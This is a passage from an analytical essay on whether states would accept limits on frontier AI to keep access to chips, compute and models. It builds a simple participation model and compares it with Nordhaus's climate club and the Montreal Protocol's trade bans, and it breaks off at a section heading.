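# Whether states would accept limits on frontier AI to keep access to chips and other inputs

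## How a state decides whether to join a club that can deny it inputs

A club of states is a group of countries that accept burdens or rules in return for benefits they can refuse to outsiders. This power to exclude distinguishes a club from an ordinary treaty. A country that stays out of a clean-air agreement, for example, still breathes the cleaner air, so it has a reason to leave the effort to its neighbours. The best-known modern design is the climate club of the American economist William Nordhaus, whose members price carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from nonmembers. A country joins if cutting its emissions costs less than the tariff would. Real climate clubs have been more modest, and Unger argues in *Climate club politics* that academics and politicians alike overlook the gap between the idealised club and what such groups achieve.

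Some proposals for governing advanced AI borrow this design and replace the tariff with a refusal to supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Access to the chips is the main incentive to sign. The United States issued a somewhat similar rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 but never enforced it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as an offer of leading American models and large clusters of chips to destinations that accept safety and security conditions.

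Looser AI clubs already exist. About two dozen countries have joined Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative from December 2025 on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI models. It sets no limits on AI, but American officials have drafted a letter warning partners that they cannot also belong to a competing framework, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, had 29 founding signatories in July 2026. Kazakhstan is the only country known to be in both, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

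All of these proposed clubs depend on how each government weighs the benefits of joining against the limits it would have to accept. The choice is easy when the club can withhold a lot and asks for little. It is much harder for a government that expects AI to settle who dominates militarily or economically, because the limits would take away its chance at what it wants most.

### The inputs a club can withhold

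AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". Compute is by far the easiest of these to withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset, and that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object, and whoever has it can stop others from using it. A few firms also dominate key steps in the supply chain, including designing chips, fabricating them and making the machines that print the finest circuits.

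Losing compute also harms a state. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. But most compute is used to run finished models for users, so a country short of chips loses everyday services as well as its chance to train a leading model.

Suppliers can refuse at four points. The obvious one is the chips themselves, which a seller can also choose to sell with conditions. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed its terms for certain chips bound for China. The conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include a ban on military end uses, screening of customers, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume the seller ships to American customers.

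Denying a country chipmaking equipment works more slowly than denying it chips, because it keeps the country from making substitutes for the chips it cannot buy. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light. According to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders estimate that when Chinese firms make advanced chips on older machines, about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

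For years, a company that could not import a chip could use one in another country through cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Since training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, a denied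 customer can still rent enough for modest commercial work but far too little for a frontier model.

Access to finished models is the newest of the four, and the least settled in law. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department restored access to one of them, Mythos 5, for a list of trusted partners. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) doubts that export law suits this purpose, because it governs transfers across borders, while the models stay on American servers and foreigners reach them through the cloud. The November rule also dropped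 the Diffusion Rule's separate control on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model.

Few countries can do any of this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

### The limits a club might ask for

In return, the club would want members to limit AI development, and most proposals set the limits in training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that the thresholds at which regulation would begin differ ten-thousandfold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10^21 FLOP, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. For comparison, the EU's AI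 Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and a few add a ban above that. The drafters expect to revise the thresholds regularly because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute each year.

A state would also have to consider inspections and security rules. Scholefield and colleagues recommend audits of a developer's models, management and protection against theft, with a network of national AI safety institutes that could halt a project. The audits would rely on tests that researchers regard as immature, and the UK's institute has conceded that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government might therefore open its laboratories to foreign inspectors and still not learn for certain that a rival's model is harmless.

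How much a state gives up depends heavily on the level of the compute cap. A country with no plans for a frontier model gives up almost nothing under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but a cap of 10^21 FLOP would restrict far more ordinary AI development.

### The participation condition

Suppose a government has one choice: accept the limits and receive the inputs, or refuse and go without. Five quantities decide the matter.

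- V is the value of the inputs for the uses that the club permits, such as running models in hospitals and factories.
- s is the share of V that the state can replace outside the club, with home-made chips, smuggled ones, or another supplier's.
- R is the value to the state of the other members' restraint.
- S is the strategic stake: what the state thinks unrestricted frontier AI is worth, or keeping a rival from having it alone.
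- q is the state's chance of reaching S outside the club, while the club denies it inputs.

Inside, the state gets V and R and gives up S. Outside, it keeps sV and has a chance of S worth qS on average. It does at least as well inside when V + R ≥ sV + qS, which rearranges to

(1 − s)V + R ≥ qS.

On the left stands what only the club can provide, and on the right what the limits cost.

V excludes whatever the club forbids, and any burden from inspections is subtracted from it. R counts only restraint that depends on this state's joining. If the others would limit themselves anyway, the state benefits from their restraint whether or not it joins, so that restraint doesn't count. R is therefore close to zero for most small countries, because no great power will shelve a training run to get their signatures. It can be very large for a state whose chief rival will sign only if it does. R also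 shrinks if the dangerous parties stay out. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes this objection to a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for democracies to share chips among themselves and restrict adversaries, on the grounds that the risks he fears do not stop at the coalition's borders.

Of the two outside options, s can be high while q is low. A country can cover much of its everyday need for AI with older chips and open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and still have no prospect of building a frontier system. Because q is what the deciding officials believe their chances are, an overconfident government will refuse an offer that a better-informed one would take.

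In this invented example, V = 100 in arbitrary units and s = 0.4, so membership offers 60 that the state could not get elsewhere. The last column gives the break-even chance. If the state thinks its odds outside are better than that, it stays out.

| s | R | Stake S | (1 − s)V + R | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 90 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
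| 0.7 | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

A state that values unrestricted frontier AI twice as much as the permitted uses needs nearly a one-in-three chance of success before going it alone makes sense. If it values unrestricted AI ten times as much, a 6% chance is enough, though that rises to 15% if the other states' restraint is worth 90 to it. The last row shows the same high-stakes state after some years of building substitutes, when the offer is half as attractive. An offer that is good enough in the first year of denial may therefore not be good enough in the fifth. Something similar is happening in one input market. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

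Trust in the supplier also matters. If the state thinks there is only a 75% chance that the club will honour its side, and would otherwise fall back on substitutes, the 60 falls to 45 and the break-even chance for the high stake falls to 4.5%. Governments have reason for such doubt. Washington issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The June order on Anthropic's models applied to allies as well as adversaries. In The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that the United States would not use this leverage.

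The condition also assumes that members keep the rules. A state could join, collect the chips and train a forbidden model in secret, so a club needs inspections and punishments for its own members too. These can put states off joining. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that models AI developers, finds that a larger fine deters cheating but may discourage participation, while better detection deters cheating without that side effect. Reducing false accusations helps with both compliance and participation. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to states.

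### How denial differs from a tariff

A tariff costs a country money but leaves it just as able to burn coal, whereas denial takes away part of the means of doing what the club forbids. If q₀ is the state's chance of reaching S when it stays out and nobody denies it anything, denial lowers its expected payoff by (1 − s)V from ordinary uses plus (q₀ − q)S from the lower chance of reaching S. The second term grows with the stake and with how necessary the input is, unlike the loss from a tariff on a country's general exports.

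Suppose q₀ is 50% and denial cuts it to 10%, with V and s as before and R at zero. The state with a stake of 200 would lose 60 + 80 = 140 from denial. By joining, it would give up its 50% chance, worth 100, so it joins. The state with a stake of 1,000 would lose 60 + 400 = 460 from denial, more than three times as much, but it would lose 500 by joining, so it stays out.

The size of the losses from denial is thus a poor guide to whether denial will work. The outcome depends on q, the state's remaining chance of success. If the club had cut q to 5% instead of 10%, the penalty would have been 510 and the high-stakes state would have joined. A control that makes a frontier programme much slower and more expensive without stopping it can impose huge losses and still not change the decision.

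Whether real controls can apply that much pressure is disputed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they cannot, because smugglers move chips through third countries and developers get more out of the hardware they have. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released highly competitive models despite the controls, but acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing resources. Smuggling raises both s and q, whereas better algorithms raise q even without extra chips, and customs enforcement cannot prevent that.

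The reward for joining also differs from a tariff club's. A country that enters a climate club regains the ordinary trade that the tariff would have taken, and may use the proceeds as it likes. A member of an AI club gets chips but is barred from the use it may value most. Under the January 2026 terms for China, for example, the buyer may use the chips for commercial work but not for military purposes. This is why the left side of the condition contains V and not the full worth of the chips. Sending more chips would raise V, but it would not give a state the forbidden use it wants.

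A joint laboratory would soften this. If members share what it produces, part of S comes back to them inside the club.

### When any penalty would be worth bearing

People who doubt that states will ever accept limits on AI sometimes argue that the prize is so great that any penalty is worth bearing. In the terms above, they claim that qS exceeds (1 − s)V + R even when the club withholds everything it can and the state can replace none of it. In the example, (1 − s)V + R is 100 when s is zero, so a state with a stake of 1,000 still refuses if its chance is better than 10%. The club may add other punishments, such as the import restrictions that the November 2026 rule raises as a possibility for countries that tolerate evasion. These would increase (1 − s)V + R, but the doubters claim that no increase will ever be enough.

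The claim requires q to be above zero as well as a large S. If q is zero, the right side is zero however large the stake, and the state should take the chips. If q is tiny but above zero, the decision depends on the size of the stake. With a stake of 100,000, the break-even chance in the example is 0.06%, which no intelligence service can tell from zero. A government with a near-boundless stake is therefore left to judge whether success is conceivable at all, and officials with a national AI programme to defend will usually decide that it is.

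R must also be small. A state may want frontier AI mainly to keep an enemy from getting it first. If the club really could bind that enemy, it would offer the state most of what it wants.

### What the stake consists of

S combines motives that respond very differently to a club's offer, and the club can do most about the fear that a rival will get there first. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 in the example comes from this fear and only 100 from wanting frontier AI for its own sake. If the state thinks its rival's promise of restraint has a one in ten chance of holding, R is 90, as in the third row of the table. If it thinks the odds are even, R is 450 and the break-even chance rises to 51%. Good inspections are then worth more to the club than extra chips, but the rival must itself accept the limits. If the club's leader keeps unrestricted frontier AI for itself and asks the others to abstain,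 R is zero for a frightened state. The simple condition takes q and R as given, whereas models of an AI race between rivals derive both from the race itself.

A state's military stake overlaps with this fear, and the state may also want superiority for its own use. Restraint by other states removes the threat but does not satisfy that ambition. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised military systems can be dangerous while using little compute, so a cap on large training runs would not reach them. If the club's other rules do not restrict them either, a member can keep building them, and they do not belong in S.

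Much of what governments call an economic stake belongs in V, because productivity comes from using AI widely, and a member can buy both the chips and the models for that. Chatham House similarly notes that the AI race is also about spreading the technology through the economy, which does not always take the largest models. S still includes the profit and bargaining power of supplying frontier AI, and the safety of not depending on another supplier. Medium-sized countries are especially concerned about that dependence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* lists sovereignty, democratic values, competitiveness, innovation and national security as reasons for what it calls bridge powers to build frontier models together. Such a partnership would also change the calculation. A country with a 2% chance of success alone and a stake of 1,000 has an expected gain of 20, so it should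 accept an offer worth 60. If pooling money and chips raises the chance to 10%, the expected gain is 100 and it should decline.

The *Blueprint*'s list does not include prestige, but this is weak evidence that prestige doesn't matter, since governments seldom mention it in policy papers. A club would struggle to satisfy this motive, because neither conditional access to chips nor a rival's restraint confers prestige. A respectable national model can sometimes be enough, even if it is neither the first nor the best, so q for that purpose can be high even under tight controls. Whether a state seeking prestige would refuse to join then depends on the club's cap. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a government could have both its national model and its membership, while at 10^21 it would probably have to choose.

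## Nordhaus's climate club and the point where countries stop joining

The participation condition is easiest to study where only money is at stake. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated whether fifteen regions would cut their emissions to avoid a tariff, and at what point they would rather pay it. A small tariff gets almost every region to join a club that requires modest cuts. Most regions stay out if the club requires deep cuts, and the world can then cut emissions less than it would have under a laxer club.

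### Why countries free-ride without a penalty

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, so a country that pays to cut its emissions gets only a small part of the benefit. Economists call the total harm from one more ton the social cost of carbon. In the simplest version of Nordhaus's model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the global social cost multiplied by its share of world output. If the global social cost is $25 and the country produces a tenth of world output, its best price is $2.50. Given countries' actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of the efficient level.

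Two countries can do better by agreeing on a higher carbon price, since each then gains from the other's emissions cuts. But as more countries join, the best price for the group rises, and so does the gain from leaving while still benefiting from the others' cuts. If all countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, with an average price one-fifth of the efficient one.

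The Kyoto Protocol, which bound rich countries to limit their emissions, had no penalty for staying out. Nordhaus notes in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the protocol as first designed would have covered 63% of 1990 emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth of the world's emissions. When he started his simulation with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, every run ended with all countries acting alone.

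### How the model works

Nordhaus's penalty is a uniform tariff on everything that members import from nonmembers. He chose this over taxing imports by their carbon content, as many other economists propose, because most emissions come from goods that aren't traded internationally. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal plants.

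A small tariff also benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers absorb part of the cost. Nordhaus estimates that an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would raise US national income by 0.1% and lower China's by 0.018%. Club members therefore have an incentive to punish outsiders. Most sanctions lack this advantage. A country that refuses to sell chips, for instance, gives up the revenue.

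The fifteen regions include single countries, such as China and India, and groups, such as Latin America. A region's welfare is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus climate damage, plus or minus the effects of tariffs. Nordhaus tried target carbon prices of $12.5, $25, $50 and $100 a ton with tariffs from 0 to 10%, for a total of 44 combinations. In each he set the target equal to the global social cost of carbon, so the $100 club faces more damage per ton of emissions as well as a higher required carbon price.

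He then looked for a stable coalition, meaning one in which no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 coalitions. Instead of comparing them all, his algorithm starts with one and switches some randomly chosen regions between member and nonmember. If those regions gain, it keeps the change and tries again. It stops when no switch improves on the current coalition or when it starts repeating the same coalitions. Within a limit of 50,000 rounds, it found a stable coalition for 38 of the 44 combinations.

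### The American decision at $25 a ton

In Nordhaus's worked example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club that includes all the other high-income countries. The club has a target price of $25 and a tariff of 4%. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Tariff | US choice | Cost of cuts | Climate damage avoided | Trade effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Join | −11.9 | +10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
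| 0% | Stay out | −0.3 | +7.3 | 0 | +7.0 |
| 4% | Join | −11.9 | +10.7 | +36.7 | +35.5 |
| 4% | Stay out | −0.3 | +7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, joining the club costs the United States an extra $11.6 billion in emissions cuts and saves it an extra $3.4 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion. The United States gets most of its benefit from the club, $7.3 billion, without joining, nearly all of it from other countries' cuts.

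The tariff changes only the trade column. The United States loses $15.6 billion if it stays out, because members tax its exports, and gains $36.7 billion if it joins, because it taxes imports from the countries still outside. The difference is $52.3 billion, and subtracting the $8.2 billion leaves a gain of $44.1 billion from joining.

More than two-thirds of the trade effect is thus a reward for taxing outsiders, and that reward disappears once everyone has joined. The $15.6 billion penalty alone would still be enough here, since it exceeds the $8.2 billion cost of the climate rules. The margin is thinner with a lower tariff. Nordhaus estimates that with a 2% tariff and every other region in the club, the United States would lose $10 billion by staying out, which exceeds the cost of the climate rules by less than $2 billion.

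### Why the $100 club fails

No region joins at any price if the tariff is zero. With a tariff, participation depends heavily on how much the club asks for.

| Target price | Emissions cut if all join | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 | 9% | All or most regions join, even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | Six regions stay out at 1%; all join from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | Two regions stay out at 6% |
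| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

With a target carbon price of $50, a tariff of 5% or more secures over 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. With a $100 target, the club does no better than the $50 club until the tariff reaches the top of the range. At medium tariffs it does worse, and the average carbon price the world actually pays is lower than under the $50 target. Nordhaus compares this with the Laffer curve, in which a high enough tax rate raises less revenue than a lower one.

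Countries stop joining because the cost of joining rises much faster than the target price, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. When the price doubles, the cuts in the table also double, and each further cut costs more than the last, so the total cost quadruples. Scaling up the American example this way gives a net climate loss of about $33 billion a year at a target price of $50 and $131 billion at $100. If the same countries are members, a 4% tariff is still worth $52.3 billion to the United States, so it would join at $50 but refuse at $100, with the switch at about $63.

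The collapse gets worse as members leave, because a tariff only hurts a country's sales to the club. If members that buy half of those sales leave, the same tariff does roughly half the damage, and other countries that were barely willing to join have a reason to leave too. With a target carbon price of $100 and a 9% tariff, the algorithm never settled on a coalition and moved among ones that averaged 3.9 members. The feedback also works in the other direction, since each new member makes it more expensive for the rest to stay out.

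A club that withholds chips would depend less on its number of members than a climate club does. Its penalty would stay strong however many importers left, as long as the few countries that make the chips and the chipmaking machines all remained members. If one of those suppliers left, the penalty could suddenly become much weaker.

The climate club comparison applies only partly to AI. A state with a larger strategic stake in AI gives up more by accepting limits, just as a country gives up more by joining a climate club with a higher target carbon price. But a larger stake also increases the loss from being denied chips and other inputs, whereas the loss from a tariff does not grow with the target price. The $100 result is therefore a good guide to AI if states outside the agreement would keep a fair chance of building frontier systems, but a poor one if denial would leave them almost no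 chance.

### Which regions stay out

Across the 40 combinations with a tariff above zero, the average region joined in 68%. Canada joined in 88%, the European Union in 83%, the United States in 70%, China and Russia in 63% each, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%.

Regions tend to join if they trade a lot, can cut emissions cheaply, and expect heavy climate damage. They tend to stay out if their economies emit a lot of carbon for each dollar of output. South Africa tends to stay out for this reason, as it must either make expensive cuts or pay tariffs on its exports. Nordhaus counts India among the countries with high climate damage and finds that it gains under every version of the club. Its rate of joining is still low, probably because it often gains more by staying out and benefiting from other countries' cuts.

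Regions also disagree about how high the target carbon price should be. When the global social cost of carbon is $25, South Africa would prefer a target of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the Middle East $40. The Niskanen Center's *potential challenges to a climate club* notes that governments struggle to agree on a carbon price even at home. Nordhaus's calculations fix the target in advance, so countries only decide whether to accept it. Real negotiators would have to agree on one first, and might avoid the $100 problem by settling for a lower price.

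### Retaliation

Nordhaus assumes that nonmembers do not retaliate, because a climate treaty would amend trade law to forbid it. In his American example, the United States would still do better inside the club unless retaliation cost it more than $44.1 billion a year, which is more than its whole gain from taxing outsiders. A small club of weaker economies could withstand far less retaliation.

In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) starts from the threat of a trade war. Drawing on other economists' work, he argues that a small club lacks the trading power to deter retaliation and that the United States may be "too big to punish" at all. In his design, a first tier of countries sets its own carbon price and requires all other countries to charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The first tier picks the highest fraction that the others will accept without retaliating.

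The most promising first tier in Iverson's model is the United States and the European Union. Their carbon price is 60% of the global social cost, and the rest of the world charges 43% of theirs. This produces 32% of the efficient cuts, compared with 9% for an ordinary club of the same two members that attracts nobody else and 7% when every country acts alone. If the two cannot discipline each other, the 32% drops to 16%. These numbers rest on his assumptions about how much pressure countries will take before they retaliate, which nobody has measured for a club like this.

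In Iverson's climate club, more countries cooperate because less is asked of them than of the leaders. The leaders accept this because each dollar they add to their own carbon price also raises everyone else's. A chip club whose leader kept unrestricted frontier AI while asking the others to abstain would ask more of the others than of its leader.

Larger alliances do better still in the more detailed trade model of *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour 2025). In that model, tariffs used as a penalty can achieve between 33% and 68% of the efficient cut in emissions, depending on which countries found the club. Iverson reports that the 68% requires the United States, the EU and China to commit from the start. For AI, that would mean the main rivals joining before the club put pressure on anyone else.

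### Side payments

Nordhaus also rules out payments between members, since bargaining over them can break up an agreement. Suppose three regions share a surplus of 300 units equally and a majority can change the deal. Two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more, and the bargaining can continue because some majority can always gain by changing the division. He would exempt the poorest countries from penalties for staying out until they reached middle income.

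Later work suggests that leaving out payments gives up a useful tool. Dutta and Mateen (2025) find that a club without payments never has more than three members in their model. If members can pay nonmembers to cooperate, the club can grow to half of all countries, and if nonmembers can pay too, every country may join. Payments could be especially useful where penalties cannot be made large enough, because they lower the cost of joining. But they would do little to persuade a state that stays out mainly because it fears a rival.

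### Rising targets and changing technology

The 2015 model covers a single period, but an efficient climate policy would raise the carbon price over time, and Nordhaus acknowledged that he could not tell whether a club would survive the increases. *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus 2021) extends the model to many periods. He found that tariffs alone could not support very deep emissions cuts because the cuts would be too expensive, and that rapid progress in clean technology alone would not be enough because countries would still free-ride. With both, the club could reach the ambitious goals of international climate policy.

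*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) assumes that members cooperate only partly, and finds that an agreement can then be large and gain members over time. As in Iverson's design, countries are more willing to join when the agreement demands less.

Clean technology can make deep emissions cuts cheap enough for a climate club that requires them to survive. Progress in AI probably has the opposite effect on an AI club, because it raises both the value of what members give up and outsiders' chances of developing it on their own. Reliable safety tests might help an AI club as cheap solar panels help a climate club, if they allow the club to permit more kinds of AI without adding danger.

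### Economic welfare and relative power

In Nordhaus's model, a government maximises its own country's economic welfare and doesn't care how its rivals fare. It would accept a deal that gave it $10 billion and its enemy $100 billion. Governments that expect to fight or compete with each other often do care how much their rivals gain.

This omission may matter little for climate policy. Nordhaus estimates that American membership would cut emissions by about 800 million tons a year, which would save other countries $16 billion in damage. Even if Washington counted each of those dollars as a loss to itself, joining would still leave it about $28 billion ahead in the example above, ignoring the effects on other countries' trade. The tariff also helps a government that worries about its relative position, since it takes money from outsiders.

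Members of an AI club would have to give up relative power. Nordhaus's model has no term for this loss, which is the main reason its finding that small tariffs are enough to get countries to join cannot simply be applied to AI.

The model also leaves out catastrophe. Nordhaus assumes that each extra ton of emissions does the same damage, and considers only briefly what would happen if damage became unlimited beyond some level. Countries could then divide the effort in many ways and still keep the world below the threshold. Such an agreement might hold if one country left, but not if several entered and left at once. People who want limits on AI often fear this kind of threshold, so a model in which damage rises steadily may also be wrong about how much restraint is worth to the members.

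### What climate clubs have done in practice

No government has tried Nordhaus's design. Unger reviewed the research and found no existing climate club that imposes tariffs on outsiders. The G7 and the German government started a body called the Climate Club in 2022, and it has grown to 46 members. Most other clubs exchange technical knowledge, raise awareness and help governments write policy.

Even when clubs set targets, their members often give up little. According to a study Unger cites, most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either used no coal for power when they joined or had nearly finished phasing it out. About 160 countries have signed the Global Methane Pledge to cut methane emissions by 30% by 2030, but four years after its launch only a few had made concrete plans. A large membership is therefore weak evidence that a club has changed its members' behaviour, and this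 also applies to AI clubs that impose no limits.

The closest thing to a penalty is the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* notes that EU institutions also hope it will push other countries towards climate policies as strict as their own. But the mechanism taxes the carbon in particular goods, an approach Nordhaus rejected as too weak. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that even the best-designed carbon border taxes would achieve only 3.4% of what an efficient worldwide carbon price would.

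Some proposals would go further. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) sets out a plan by Tarr in which members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050 and tax the carbon-intensive goods they import from or export to nonmembers. The export tax would make these goods more expensive for nonmembers, so it lies somewhere between a tariff and a refusal to supply.

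The economist Scott Barrett reviewed existing environmental treaties and found very few that led countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done alone. Nordhaus reports that the successful ones used penalties from outside the problem, such as trade restrictions. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which barred trade in the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out.

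## The Montreal Protocol, which barred trade in the restricted chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers once used these chemicals widely in refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. The Protocol bars members from trading the restricted chemicals with outsiders, whereas Nordhaus's club uses a tariff, so the Protocol is the closest successful precedent for a club that withholds chips. Twenty-four countries negotiated it and every member of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

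The trade ban helped, but the countries it worked on had little to lose by joining.

### What Article 4 bans

The trade rules are in Article 4. The UN Environment Programme, which hosts the treaty's secretariat, publishes both the 1987 and the current wording under the title *Article 4*.

| Trade with nonparties | 1987 text | Amended text, for the original chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban within a year of the treaty taking effect | Ban from 1 January 1990 |
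| Exports of the chemicals | Ban from 1 January 1993, for developing-country parties only | Ban from 1 January 1993, for all parties |
| Imports of products containing them | List within three years, ban within a year of the list taking effect | List by 1 January 1992, ban within a year of its taking effect |
| Imports of products made with them but not containing them | Decision on feasibility within five years | Decision on feasibility by 1 January 1994 |

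The 1987 protocol let rich countries keep exporting to nonparties, but from 1993 it counted those exports against the exporter's own limit. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, and from that year exports to nonparties could no longer be subtracted (text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). Suppose a country has a limit of 100 tons, makes 120 and sells 20 abroad. If the buyer is a party, the country's consumption is 100 tons, which is within its limit, but if the buyer is a nonparty, it is 120 tons, which is a breach. The amendments agreed in London in 1990 replaced this rule with a ban on exports to nonparties.

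The parties never adopted the ban in the last row. In 1992 they asked their technical panel to study it (UNEP, *Decision IV/27*), and a year later they concluded that it was "not feasible" at that stage (UNEP, *Decision V/17*). A refrigerator with CFCs in its cooling circuit still contains them when it reaches the border, and customs officers can work from a list of such goods. But electronics factories also used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and officers can't tell by looking at a board whether it was cleaned that way.

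Three smaller rules would be useful to anyone drafting an AI club. First, parties must discourage exports to nonparties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not newly subsidise such exports, but they may freely supply technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals. Second, a meeting of the parties can waive the trade bans for a nonparty that obeys the limits and reports its data. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes the case of Colombia, which the parties considered under this rule in 1992. Third, a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a nonparty for that chemical. The parties could therefore keep adding chemicals without letting older members refuse the new limits and still trade in those chemicals. An AI club that had to lower its compute thresholds every few years would need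 a similar rule.

### How the ban changed the decision to join

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the trade restriction the main incentive to take part. The threat to cut off trade was credible because members would have benefited from carrying it out. Without a ban, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their output back to members. Because of this leakage, as economists call it, members would have paid for cuts that did the ozone layer little good.

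Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the payoffs in a model that Barrett published in 2016. Suppose there are N identical countries, and that trade with each of the others is worth g to a country. Membership costs c, which is what the country spends on cutting its emissions minus its own benefit from those cuts. If z other countries have joined, a country that also joins loses c and its trade with the N − 1 − z outsiders. A country that stays out loses its trade with the z members. Both enjoy the members' cuts, so these cancel out. Joining is better when

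gz > c + g(N − 1 − z), or z > (N − 1)/2 + c/(2g).

In this invented example, there are 101 countries, g is 1 and c is 20.

| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 |

Without the ban, a country would lose 20 by joining, however many others had joined, so every country would wait for the others to act. With the ban, a country prefers to stay out if fewer than 60 others have joined and to join if more than 60 have. The ban therefore turns the free-riding problem into a coordination problem with a tipping point at 60. If c is 80, the tipping point rises to 90. If c is more than 100, no country joins even if all the others have, because losing all its trade is still a smaller loss than joining.

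A treaty needs a way to reach the tipping point, because having no members is also a stable outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain that the Protocol solved this problem by requiring a minimum number of participants, chosen with the tipping point in mind. In a laboratory experiment, they compared this approach with one in which a single player could force everyone into a game that linked trade to the public good. When one player could impose the link, groups tried it more often but coordinated less often. Groups that linked the two issues only after enough members had voted for it did better overall. American chip controls look more like the single-player approach, since Washington began them without waiting for others to agree.

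The ozone treaty also had the advantage that no outsider had much to retaliate with over refrigerants. Barrett and Dannenberg find that linking trade to a public good is more likely to fail if outsiders can retaliate.

### Whether countries joined because of the ban

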